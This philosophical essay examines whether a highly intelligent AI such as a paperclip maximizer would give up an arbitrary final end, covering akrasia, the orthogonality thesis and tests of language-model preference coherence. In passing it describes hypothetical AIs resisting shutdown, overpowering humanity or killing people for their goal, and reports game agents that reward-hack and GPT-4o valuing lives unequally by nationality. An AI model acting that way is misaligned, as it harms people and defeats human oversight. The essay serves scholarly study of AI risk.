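Suppose the maximizer believes it ought to stop because its factories hurt people. It then forms an intention to stop, but only because a billionaire has promised it a trillion paperclips if it does. Its belief and its intention now match, although it is still pursuing its old end.

Coates argues in *The Enkratic Requirement* that this kind of match is not enough, and that an agent must also base its belief about what it should do and its intention to do it on the same considerations. Otherwise it treats those considerations inconsistently, as reasons for the belief but not for the intention. The machine's reason for stopping would then have to be that its factories hurt people. This makes the requirement more relevant to final ends, since a machine that stops in order to make more paperclips has changed its plans but not its final end.

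Southwood has a related doubt about Broome's view that a person can reason from "I ought to do this" to an intention to do it. If someone asks why you are sending a paper to a certain journal, you should mention what makes it a good idea, such as the journal's quality, rather than say "because I ought to." Similarly, the maximizer should explain its decision to stop by mentioning the people it would otherwise hurt. If Southwood is right, a belief about what one ought to do is not itself a proper basis for giving up an end. Akrasia could still be a fault, but the maximizer would have to correct it by responding to the considerations that supported its belief.

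### Agents without beliefs about what they ought to do

A maximizer with no beliefs about what it ought to do cannot violate the enkratic requirement. It may predict perfectly what people will say about its factories without accepting any of it.

One might doubt that such a machine could reason about what to do at all. On a common view, which Broome calls the higher-order account, arriving at an attitude by reasoning requires believing at some stage that one ought to have that attitude. Broome rejects this view in *Précis*. He thinks that to reason is to follow a rule in operating on the contents of one's attitudes, while keeping track of which contents one believes and which one intends. The maximizer could reason as follows:

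- I shall make paperclips.
- I can make paperclips only if I get wire.
- So I shall get wire.

The first line expresses an intention, the second a belief and the third a new intention. None of them contains the word "ought". According to Broome, such reasoning is correct if the rule the agent follows matches something that rationality permits, even if the agent has no view about what rationality permits.

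This seems enough to count as reasoning about what to do, but it is reasoning about means. The machine could also compare two possible ends by how many paperclips each would lead to. It could not consider whether paperclips are worth pursuing, because it has no beliefs about what is worth doing. Someone who reserves "deliberation" for that question can deny that the machine deliberates about its end, but this does not make the machine incoherent.

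A different objection is that an agent with no beliefs about what it ought to do could not have intentions either. Some philosophers think an intention is a special kind of belief about what one ought to do. If so, the maximizer already believes it ought to make paperclips. The enkratic requirement would then apply to it, but would support its end.

### Whether akrasia can be clear-eyed

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that people can knowingly act against their judgment of what is best. In the twentieth century, R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion from the meaning of such judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* explains that Hare thought judging that one ought to do something has a special connection to action, unlike judging that one thing is more expensive than another.

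If Socrates or Hare is right, a maximizer that really believed it ought to stop, and was able to, would stop. This would connect the belief to the end more tightly than any requirement could. But it would also make the belief harder to attribute, because if the machine could stop but went on making paperclips, we would have to conclude that it did not really believe it ought to stop. Some sceptics add that a requirement is genuine only if people can violate it, so if akrasia is impossible, rationality doesn't forbid it.

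Donald Davidson tried to show how akrasia, or weakness of will, is possible. On his account, a weak-willed person judges that one option is better in light of everything she has considered, but judges outright that the other is better, and acts on the second judgment. A maximizer could similarly judge that stopping is better in light of everything it has considered, but judge outright that carrying on is better. According to Tenenbaum, many philosophers deny that weak-willed people make this outright judgment, and some, including David Pears and Michael Bratman, think that people can act even against an outright judgment.

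Ordinary experience seems to support Pears and Bratman, since people light cigarettes while sincerely saying that they shouldn't. We can also imagine a machine that uses its belief that it ought to stop making paperclips when it answers questions and draws conclusions, but chooses plans only by how many paperclips they produce. Hare would say that the machine doesn't really believe it ought to stop. Broome can accept that it does, because he thinks a belief about what one ought to do is like any other belief and need not include any motivation. But he also holds that rationality requires a disposition to intend what one believes one ought to do, and he says this disposition often works automatically. A machine that lacked it would be less than fully rational even before it formed the belief.

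### When the judgment is the mistake

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but finds that he cannot. Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue*, thinks the case helps to show that people who act against their best judgment need not be irrational. Part of Nomy Arpaly's own claim, quoted in the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009), is that someone may be significantly irrational if she follows her best judgment and "only trivially so" if she acts against it. The post agrees with her and applies this to cases in which the judgment itself is completely irrational.

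The comparative claim is convincing and compatible with the enkratic requirement. Huck's belief conflicts with his intention, but he would do much worse to resolve the conflict by betraying Jim. He should give up the belief instead. To show that akrasia is sometimes not irrational at all, Arpaly would need a case in which the conflict itself is faultless. In *Rationality and morality*, Mason (2007) also argues that one of Arpaly's characters, Sam, does not act akratically, whether or not he acts rationally.

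Arpaly's argument matters most for agents like Ava. If Ava's affection for her neighbours keeps her from planning their deaths, she may be responding to good reasons that her explicit reasoning has missed. A maximizer that keeps making paperclips after concluding that it ought to stop could defend itself in the same way only if it were responding to good reasons for making them. If there are no such reasons, its akrasia can't be defended as Huck's can.

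### What remains when the intention has gone

A former smoker may firmly intend never to smoke again and still crave cigarettes. She is not akratic, because the enkratic requirement governs what she intends, not what she craves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the distinction between structural and substantive rationality hold that incoherence occurs only between what Scanlon calls judgment-sensitive attitudes, and a craving is not one of them. If the maximizer's attraction to paperclips is a basic desire that no reasoning can change, the machine can keep that desire and still be coherent, as long as it no longer intends to act on it.

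A broader requirement might apply to desires as well. Reisner considers the principle that if you believe you ought to have some attitude, rationality requires you to have it. Someone who believes she ought to fear a hungry tiger but doesn't fear it would then be incoherent. Broome and Parfit reject this principle, and another of Reisner's examples suggests why. A billionaire promises Robert half her fortune if he fears that a budgie will eat him alive. Robert concludes that he ought to have this fear, but it seems odd to call him irrational for staying calm.

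Reisner replies that Robert may be wrong to believe that he ought to have the fear, and could become coherent by dropping that belief. He also doubts that we can exempt fears merely because people cannot form them at will, since the same is sometimes true of intentions. For example, Jill believes she ought to eat desiccated coconut to treat a rare disease, but she detests it and may need hypnosis before she can intend to eat it. If the broader principle is correct, a machine that believes it ought not to want paperclips is incoherent as long as it wants them.

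Training could also leave a machine disposed to make paperclips without intending to, so that it might intend to stop and still order wire. Reisner assumes that requirements of rationality apply only to mental states, because actions can fail for reasons other than irrationality. For instance, a man who believes he ought to ride a unicorn may climb onto a horse with a narwhal tusk glued to its forehead. He fails to do what he believes he ought to do, but only because he is mistaken about the horse. On Reisner's assumption, the machine also satisfies the enkratic requirement by intending to stop, even though its factories keep running.

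Requirements of coherence can still bear on what this machine intends to do about its disposition. If it intends to stop, and believes that it will stop only if it asks its engineers to retrain it, means-end coherence requires it either to intend to ask them or to give up one of those attitudes. If it believes instead that it will go on making paperclips whatever it intends, the enkratic requirement no longer requires it to intend to stop. But it may still believe that it ought to warn the engineers and that warning them is up to it, in which case the enkratic requirement applies to warning them.

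## Whether better reasoning extends to ends

A paperclip maximizer that asks its engineers to retrain it has already concluded that it ought to stop making paperclips. Many people expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to reach this conclusion. They think a machine that understood moral philosophy better than any philosopher would notice that paperclips are not worth a city full of lives. They assume that reason is a single capacity, so that a mind that becomes better at forming beliefs also becomes better at choosing ends.

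### The argument from the unity of reason

We can set out the argument in five steps:

1. Every agent has decisive reasons not to have maximizing paperclips as its only final end, whatever it wants.
2. A superhuman reasoner responds to reasons for belief better than any human being does.
3. Responding to reasons for belief and responding to reasons for ends are exercises of one capacity.
4. So a superhuman reasoner also responds to reasons for ends better than any human being does.
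5. So it would give up the end of maximizing paperclips.

The argument fails if there are no such reasons, as a purely desire-based theory implies, if the machine doesn't detect them, or if it detects them but isn't moved by them. The word "respond" obscures the difference between detecting a reason and being moved by it. With beliefs, the two are hard to separate, since someone who sees that the evidence for rain is conclusive will normally believe it will rain. But a smoker can keep smoking even though she sees that she has conclusive reasons to quit.

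The third step also has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, no possible mind could respond well to reasons for belief without also responding well to reasons for ends, which would make Bostrom's orthogonality thesis false. On the weak reading, the two abilities merely tend to develop together. The thesis could then still be true, but the machines people build may be unlikely to keep worthless ends.

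### Learning facts and learning what matters

Peter Railton supports the weak reading. His *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, quotes his suggestion that this capacity may share a root with sensitivity to evidence. If so, engineers could not easily remove it from a highly intelligent system "without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence".

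Railton draws on evidence about animals and people. His abstract in *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016) mentions foraging animals, which use general-purpose learning to build models of their surroundings, including expectations about what will happen and how good or bad it would be. According to the review essay *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he thinks AI systems should learn morality as children do, by watching how people act and respond to one another and adapting their own behaviour. He also cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths.

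The evidence about animals shows that they can learn facts and values together, but the values are their own. A fox learns which fields are worth visiting because it wants food. A maximizer could similarly learn which mines are worth digging without learning that anyone's suffering matters. Children are a better model for Railton's purpose, but they usually start with some concern for other people's approval, and a machine might not. Psychopaths are ambiguous evidence, since Dung suggests that they may understand morality and be unmoved by it.

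Dung points out that Railton does not claim that every superintelligence would be moral. If Railton's hypothesis is correct, we have reason to expect moral sensitivity in machines that learn as people do, but the hypothesis does not rule out a maximizer that acquired its abilities in some other way.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The standard argument that AI could destroy humanity requires that a machine's intelligence not lead it to better ends. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct that argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, which people have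 and which includes the ability to reflect on goals. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to whatever goal one has. On this reading, the conclusion does not follow.

Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout creates other difficulties. If the argument is about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon ask why a machine would be unable to reflect on its goals, not bother to, never revise them, or revise them without acting on the revision. People sometimes do all of these things. If the argument is about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear how the machine becomes dangerous. A chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to realize that it could win more often by controlling the electricity supply or disabling its opponents. Müller and Cannon think that a machine able to widen its view in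 this way should also be able to question its goal.

Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary which things people who warn about AI expect a machine to realize. Their example is a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. People who warn about AI expect such a machine to realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they do not expect it to realize that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, other things being equal, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

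Müller and Cannon are right that a highly capable machine could reflect on its final ends. But their argument requires that all intelligent beings would revise their ends, and the human example shows only that some do. They also compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence to an army general who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But the general changes only her means, and she can do that without asking whether the war is worth winning.

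Dung notes that an AI system might overpower humanity by being better than people in a few strategically important areas, so the argument about risk does not need a machine that surpasses people at everything. If prediction and planning are enough to overpower humanity, the machine could be dangerous even if it reasoned poorly about ends or did not reason about them at all.

### Considering a thought and accepting it

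Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers the question about the Go machine by separating two senses in which a thought can be "accessible". A machine may be able to consider whether the thought is true, or it may also be able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, but its greater intelligence makes it less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false.

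Häggström then argues that the ethical thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list are false from the machine's point of view. If its only goal is to win at Go, "better" means "leading to more wins", so keeping a promise is no better than breaking it if both lead to the same number of wins.

This seems too quick, because a machine that understands English knows that people who call promise-keeping better are not talking about Go. Häggström therefore considers definitions that do not depend on the machine's goal. For example, "worse" might mean "involving more violations of the Ten Commandments" or "leaving less pleasure minus suffering in the world". The machine could agree that killing everyone would be worse in both senses and still not care.

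A value-based theorist will answer that the machine needs to notice its decisive reason not to kill anyone, and that neither definition captures this. But if there are no such reasons, the machine's indifference is not a mistake. Müller and Cannon consider a relativist defence of this kind, on which any goal is as good as any other. They object that people who warn of AI risk have not stated or justified that assumption, and that it would make extinction a "risk" only relative to somebody's ethics. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is sceptical of objective moral truths but argues about ethics almost every day. One can also hold a desire-based theory of reasons without thinking all goals equally good. On such a theory, the machine might have no reason to spare us, but we would still have strong reason to stop it.

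### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström also explains why a maximizer might reflect on its goal and then keep it. Suppose it considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. It needs a standard for comparing them, and since it has not yet changed its goal, that standard is still the number of paperclips. Keeping its goal will usually lead to more paperclips than changing it.

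The exceptions arise when changing the goal would produce more paperclips. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI system captures the maximizer and reads its source code. The captor threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer agrees, the captor will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden.

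Say the maximizer expects a thousand paperclips to survive if it refuses, and none if it agrees and its captor breaks the promise. It does better by agreeing as long as the probability p that its captor will keep the promise satisfies

p × 10¹⁷ > 1,000,

which means that p must be greater than 10⁻¹⁴. After the change, the machine values ecosystems for their own sake, although it adopted that end only as a means to more paperclips. Häggström adds that the example may fail for an agent that follows functional decision theory, a controversial approach that some of its defenders designed partly to make agents resistant to blackmail.

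Less dramatic bargains can have the same effect. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a machine that promises Alice a reward if she helps it. Suppose her help would gain it 100 paperclips and the reward would use up 30. Once Alice has helped, the machine would have 70 paperclips if it kept its promise and 100 if it did not. Alice foresees that it will break the promise, so she refuses to help and it gets nothing. But if it can show her that it has changed its utility function so that breaking the promise would be worse for it than losing 30 paperclips, she can trust it. It then ends up with 70 paperclips, which is better than none even by its original utility function.

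These changes make sense only if others can observe at least part of the machine's utility function and the machine cares how they will treat it. A machine far more powerful than everyone else has little reason to make such changes, but one that faces many equally powerful rivals might give up almost all of its original end to survive. Miller and colleagues conclude that some combinations of intelligence and goals are unstable in some environments, but allow that every combination may be stable in at least one.

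Here intelligence changes an agent's final ends, but not because the agent has found anything wrong with them. Bargaining can also make an end worse. A kind machine might deter attackers by coming to value revenge for its own sake, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off.

### Whether the old goal has to be the standard

Someone who wants to know whether it will rain looks at the sky and does not ask which answer would help her achieve her goals. A defender of the unity argument can say that a good reasoner treats ends the same way, asking whether paperclips are worth wanting, not whether wanting them would lead to more paperclips. Häggström describes a machine that considers only the effects of having a goal. Such a machine seems possible, but his argument does not show that every capable machine would be like it.

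The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could not recognize that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would not have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He now concedes this answer is partly circular, because it assumes an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

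Bostrom notes that an agent may have final ends that concern its own ends, such as becoming someone motivated by compassion. Builders could make a machine whose final end was to pursue whatever is worth pursuing. Better reasoning about value would then change what the machine did, but this would result from how they built it and would not show that intelligence alone leads to good ends.

Three claims would together defeat most of Häggström's argument: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that learns them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The claims correspond to the three points at which the unity argument can fail. Häggström doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out, and he concludes that this possibility reduces the risk from AI without eliminating it.

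Even if all three claims are true, people might not be safe, because a machine that gives up a worthless end might adopt another that isn't good for humanity. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure. A perfectly moral machine might then convert human bodies into matter that experiences pleasure more efficiently. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested reserving the Milky Way for us and devoting almost all the rest of the accessible universe to pleasure.

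### Moral understanding without moral motivation

Dung thinks the argument from general intelligence rests on a misreading of the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that intelligence is independent of final goals, not that it is independent of the ability to reason about morality. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and answer questions about what it ought to do better than anyone else, without wanting to act on its answers. Dung adds that if the machine can be motivated only by what serves its existing goals, moral reasoning will not normally motivate it to change them.

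The condition matters because anyone who believes that moral judgements motivate people by themselves will reject it. Strong moral internalism holds that, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. If there are knowable moral truths, a superintelligence would presumably know them, and strong internalism seems to imply that it would be motivated by them.

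Dung replies that strong internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what will happen inside a machine. Suppose a machine correctly says that killing is wrong and then turns people into paperclips without hesitation. A strong internalist will conclude that it was not sincerely judging that killing is wrong, much as Hare would deny that an akratic machine believes it ought to stop. That conclusion does not rule out such a machine existing and killing people.

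A machine's inability to make genuine moral judgements need not make its predictions less accurate or its plans less effective, even if it means the machine lacks some knowledge and so does not surpass people in every area. Strong internalism therefore changes how we describe the machine's failure. We would say it had not fully grasped the moral reasons, rather than that it had grasped them and been unmoved.

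Weaker forms of internalism apply only to certain agents, such as those that are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Many internalists also think other motives can outweigh moral motivation. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers specializing in metaethics, in which about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

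Bostrom likewise denies that the orthogonality thesis depends on Hume's claim that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. Even if some beliefs can, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. A highly intelligent agent might also lack those beliefs. Engineers might build a powerful system in which nothing clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires. Finally, an agent might predict and plan very well but lack some other faculty that full rationality requires, perhaps the one needed to understand moral facts.

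These possibilities are enough to answer an argument that superintelligence must be moral, but we cannot infer from them how often a capable machine would lack the relevant faculty or have such strong desires.

### Whether anyone could build one

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents can have almost any final goal. He excludes goals too complicated for the agent to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as becoming less efficient.

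He begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward its designers specify. No real computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine it using its unlimited resources to design a machine that could exist in our world and pursue the same goal. Anyone who thinks no efficient machine could pursue paperclips must say that even AIXI would fail at this task, and that a human society would also fail if it had a million years, vast resources and a strong motive to succeed.

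Another of Armstrong's arguments starts with an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose we connect an Oracle to a machine of ordinary human ability that wants only paperclips. The machine asks about two plans:

| Plan | Paperclips | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Recycle scrap metal | 2 million | 0 |
| Dismantle a hospital | 5 million | 300 |

The machine dismantles the hospital. Together, the Oracle and the machine predict the consequences of their actions, including the deaths, with superhuman accuracy, but they select plans only by the number of paperclips.

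A defender of the unity argument could deny that an Oracle would answer such questions, or that the combination is a single reasoner. Armstrong points out that any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its possible actions to plan. Someone who thinks Oracles are impossible has to explain why only machines with certain goals could have this ability. The combination can still dismantle the hospital even if it is not a single reasoner.

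The Oracle example is a strong objection to the claim that responding to evidence and responding to reasons for ends must be the same capacity. Armstrong is more cautious about machines that people could actually build, saying that his arguments make it more likely, but do not prove, that such machines could have almost any goal. He also argues that designers who wanted a machine to have a particular goal would try to keep that goal from changing as the machine became more intelligent. This is a reason to think that people could build a paperclip maximizer if they wanted one, although few people do.

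Dung offers some evidence about how unwanted goals might arise. In standard reinforcement learning, engineers specify a reward function and a system learns to collect as much reward as it can, often very skilfully and for a wide range of reward functions. Some game-playing systems, for example, learned to move in circles because this earned more points than playing the game as intended. If the reward function determines the system's final goal, skill and goals are largely independent in such systems. Dung leaves open whether the same would hold for a machine that could handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks, or for systems trained in other ways.

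### From possible to likely

Some critics accept that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is conceivable but think we can infer little from this about the machines we should expect. We can also conceive of a being that reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, but we would expect a powerful general reasoner to accept evolution. It would also learn mathematics, even though numbers can't be observed. The critics argue that if there are objective truths about value, such a reasoner should learn those too.

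They are right that being able to imagine a machine does not make it likely. The comparison with mathematics is less convincing. A machine that makes mistakes in calculus will build furnaces that fail, and if it accepts a false theorem, it may run into a contradiction. A machine that sees nothing wrong with suffering need not make false predictions and, like the coherent Caligula, need not contradict itself. Neither training it to predict accurately nor checking its consistency would necessarily correct it. It might learn the truth about value in some other way, perhaps by feeling pain itself, but general competence does not guarantee this.

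How much the critics' argument should reassure us depends on how confident we are of each step. Suppose we think there is a 0.8 probability that decisive reasons against the maximizer's end exist, a 0.8 probability that a capable machine would detect them if they exist, and a 0.8 probability that it would act on them if it detected them. The probability that it gives up its end for those reasons is then 0.8³, or about 0.51.

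*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay, grants that a paperclip maximizer is possible, but predicts that machines with such narrow goals would tend to lose to machines that valued intelligence for its own sake. A maximizer would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and resist changes to itself that might make it more competitive. The essay compares this with human evolution, in which drives that once helped people find food and mates now contribute to mathematics and space travel.

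One objection is that a maximizer can do science and acquire computing power as means to making paperclips. The essay answers that small disadvantages matter in a ruthless competition. This may be true, but the essay doesn't estimate how large the disadvantage would be. A machine might also defeat all its rivals before the disadvantage mattered. The essay calls this possibility "the real crux", but replies that even an unrivalled machine would have to watch for new threats and control its own descendants. Those tasks would require the machine to remain intelligent, but it could still do them for the sake of paperclips.

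Even if the prediction is correct, it does not support the unity argument. Competition would favour ends that help machines survive, whether or not those ends are worth having. According to the essay, the winning machines would value intelligence, not morality, and could not be expected to be safe for humans.

According to another recent argument, moral reasoning emerges in any agent that pursues a goal, because the agent must rank its options and decide which risks are justified. A paperclip maximizer does rank its options, but by how many paperclips they would produce. This is reasoning about means, and even on this argument the final end can remain arbitrary. Giving a machine many goals might also make it safer, on this view, because it would have to weigh them all before doing anything drastic. But if the work doubled with every added goal, a thousand goals would require about 10³⁰¹ operations,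 far more than any computer could perform.

But weighing ends need not be so difficult. Once a machine had predicted how well a plan would serve each of its ends, it could score the plan using Harsanyi's weighted sum, with about a thousand multiplications. It might still act more cautiously than a machine with only one end, but that would depend on which ends its builders had chosen and how much weight each received.

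## What tests of language models show

Researchers can test some of these claims on existing AI systems. Most experiments use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and respond to written prompts. Several test whether more capable models have more coherent preferences. Others bear on the unity argument and Railton's hypothesis, which would lead us to expect a model that judges moral questions well to act well too.

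### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on a list of 500 outcomes, which included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They described two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". Models often answer the same question differently when asked again, so they usually asked each question ten times. They also presented the outcomes in both orders.

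They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. Their method assumes that the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², and that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

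Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices more accurately in models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These models also produced fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random between each pair of three options would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time. They also came closer than smaller models to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results.

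Their choices about time were less coherent. The researchers offered them a choice between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later. The larger models' choices increasingly fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which a sum t years away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value. If k is 1, an agent prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year, which counts as $750. But if we postpone both payments by five years, they count as about $167 and $214, so the agent prefers the larger sum. An agent that always discounts in this way will change its mind as the payments approach, like Parfit's man who cares half as much about pain more than twelve months away. The experiment did not test for such reversals, because one of the payments was always immediate.

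Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues compared lives in different countries by fitting the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to a model's choices about N lives from each country. If two countries have the same a, and their values of b differ by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a, then ten lives from the country with the lower b have the same utility as one life from the other. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life, although asking the model directly may produce a denial of any such preference. Swapping the two countries throughout GPT-4o's answers would leave the fit just as good, because coherence doesn't depend on which outcomes are preferred, so a good fit is not evidence that the preferences are good.

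### Order, wording and indifference

When asked to choose between options labelled "A" and "B", language models sometimes favour one label regardless of which option it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference. Averaging over both orders turns a constant "A" into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict choices better. But averaging cancels out a preference for one position whatever causes it, so it would also help if the habit were only a bias. An even split also can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. That would take Thornley's test of slightly improving one option.

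In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model can answer that it is indifferent. They also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and varied only the format, for instance by listing the answers in reverse order. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation of people's answers across countries.

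By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the prompts into six other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options. Both results could be right, because easy comparisons, such as a kayak against an asteroid strike, could keep a model's overall ranking stable even if its answers to closer comparisons vary.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with the choices they make in specific situations. When models could answer neutrally about the abstract values, their non-neutral answers agreed much better with their forced choices in the situations. When they could also answer neutrally about the situations, many consistently answered "depends" or "equal preference", and the agreement fell to around zero or below. A forced choice may therefore suggest a preference where a model would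 otherwise express none.

### Finer tests of coherence

An agent that prefers a thousand paperclips to a forest should also prefer two thousand paperclips to that forest. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this idea on 100 outcomes listed in *Utility Engineering*. They had a language model write three less attractive and three more attractive versions of each outcome, then had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 fixed alternatives. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should never choose it less often over the same alternative. Averaged across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences passed this test. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time.

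Larger models did not do steadily better. These are the pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without a setting that lets the model reason before it answers:

| Size | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning on did better than the largest with it off.

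A model can fail the test because of a small dip, but one that chose an outcome every time, however good or bad the version, would pass without responding to the improvements at all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1 per cent with reasoning on, but its choices changed unusually little from one version to the next. A dip may also come from a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, rather than from circular preferences.

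Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. When the models chose between questions to answer, cycles were rarer in more capable models (correlation −0.67). But a model that always picks the first option will produce cycles if the options are in random order, regardless of the questions. Excluding the models with strong habits of this kind weakened the correlation to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For tasks drawn from various occupations, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

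Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. Their choice is reasonable for predicting what a model will do. But a habit of picking the first option is not a preference between tasks, so losing the habit doesn't show that a model's ends have become more coherent.

Models with few preference cycles can still depart from standard theory in other ways. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found very few cycles, but the models violated the condition that adding an option should not affect the choice between the existing ones. As with Sen's polite dinner guest, whether this is a fault depends on why the added option changes the choice.

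Coherent choices may come from a crude rule. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), models chose between short-term and long-term options for various time horizons. The large commercial models were 95 to 100 per cent coherent for horizons of one to five years. The Claude models scored this high by choosing the short-term option for any horizon under ten years, and at longer horizons two of them began to choose based on the order of the options.

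There is fairly good evidence that more capable models produce fewer preference cycles, at least when the options differ widely. The evidence that their preferences become more coherent in every respect is much weaker.

### Systematic and random errors

A paperclip maximizer would go wrong in the same way every time. To see whether real models do, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave them each task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

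error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It differs from structural irrationality, since a model with contradictory beliefs could make the same mistake every time.

The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, made errors that were more random on tasks where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

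This is compatible with the finding that reasoning makes choices more coherent. Hägele and colleagues also found that giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share for most of them. The share was high when a model happened to reason longer than it usually did on the same question.

A larger random share need not mean more erratic behaviour. Suppose a model writes code that passes a certain test with probability q, and we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Then:

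- bias² = (1 − q)²
- variance = q(1 − q)
- error = (1 − q)² + q(1 − q) = 1 − q
- random share = q(1 − q)/(1 − q) = q

If the model's pass rate rises from 50% to 90%, its error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but the random share of that error rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

The experiments also used tasks with clear targets, and the researchers think the models' training objectives matched those targets well. Training a capable model on the wrong objective is one way developers might produce a paperclip maximizer, and the researchers worry that systematic error would dominate in that case.

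### Choosing an outcome and working for it

Even a perfectly coherent ranking need not show what an agent is trying to bring about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities correctly predicted about 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was selected as the best. The outcome ranked either high or low in that model's own choices. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was attached to it.

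Work done for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman instead urged the models to do well, their work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with work done without urging. So the models could produce better writing that the judges could recognize.

If the models had intended to bring about the outcomes they ranked highly and believed that this required better writing, they would have violated means-end coherence on a large scale. A simpler explanation is that the rankings do not describe their ends. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional.

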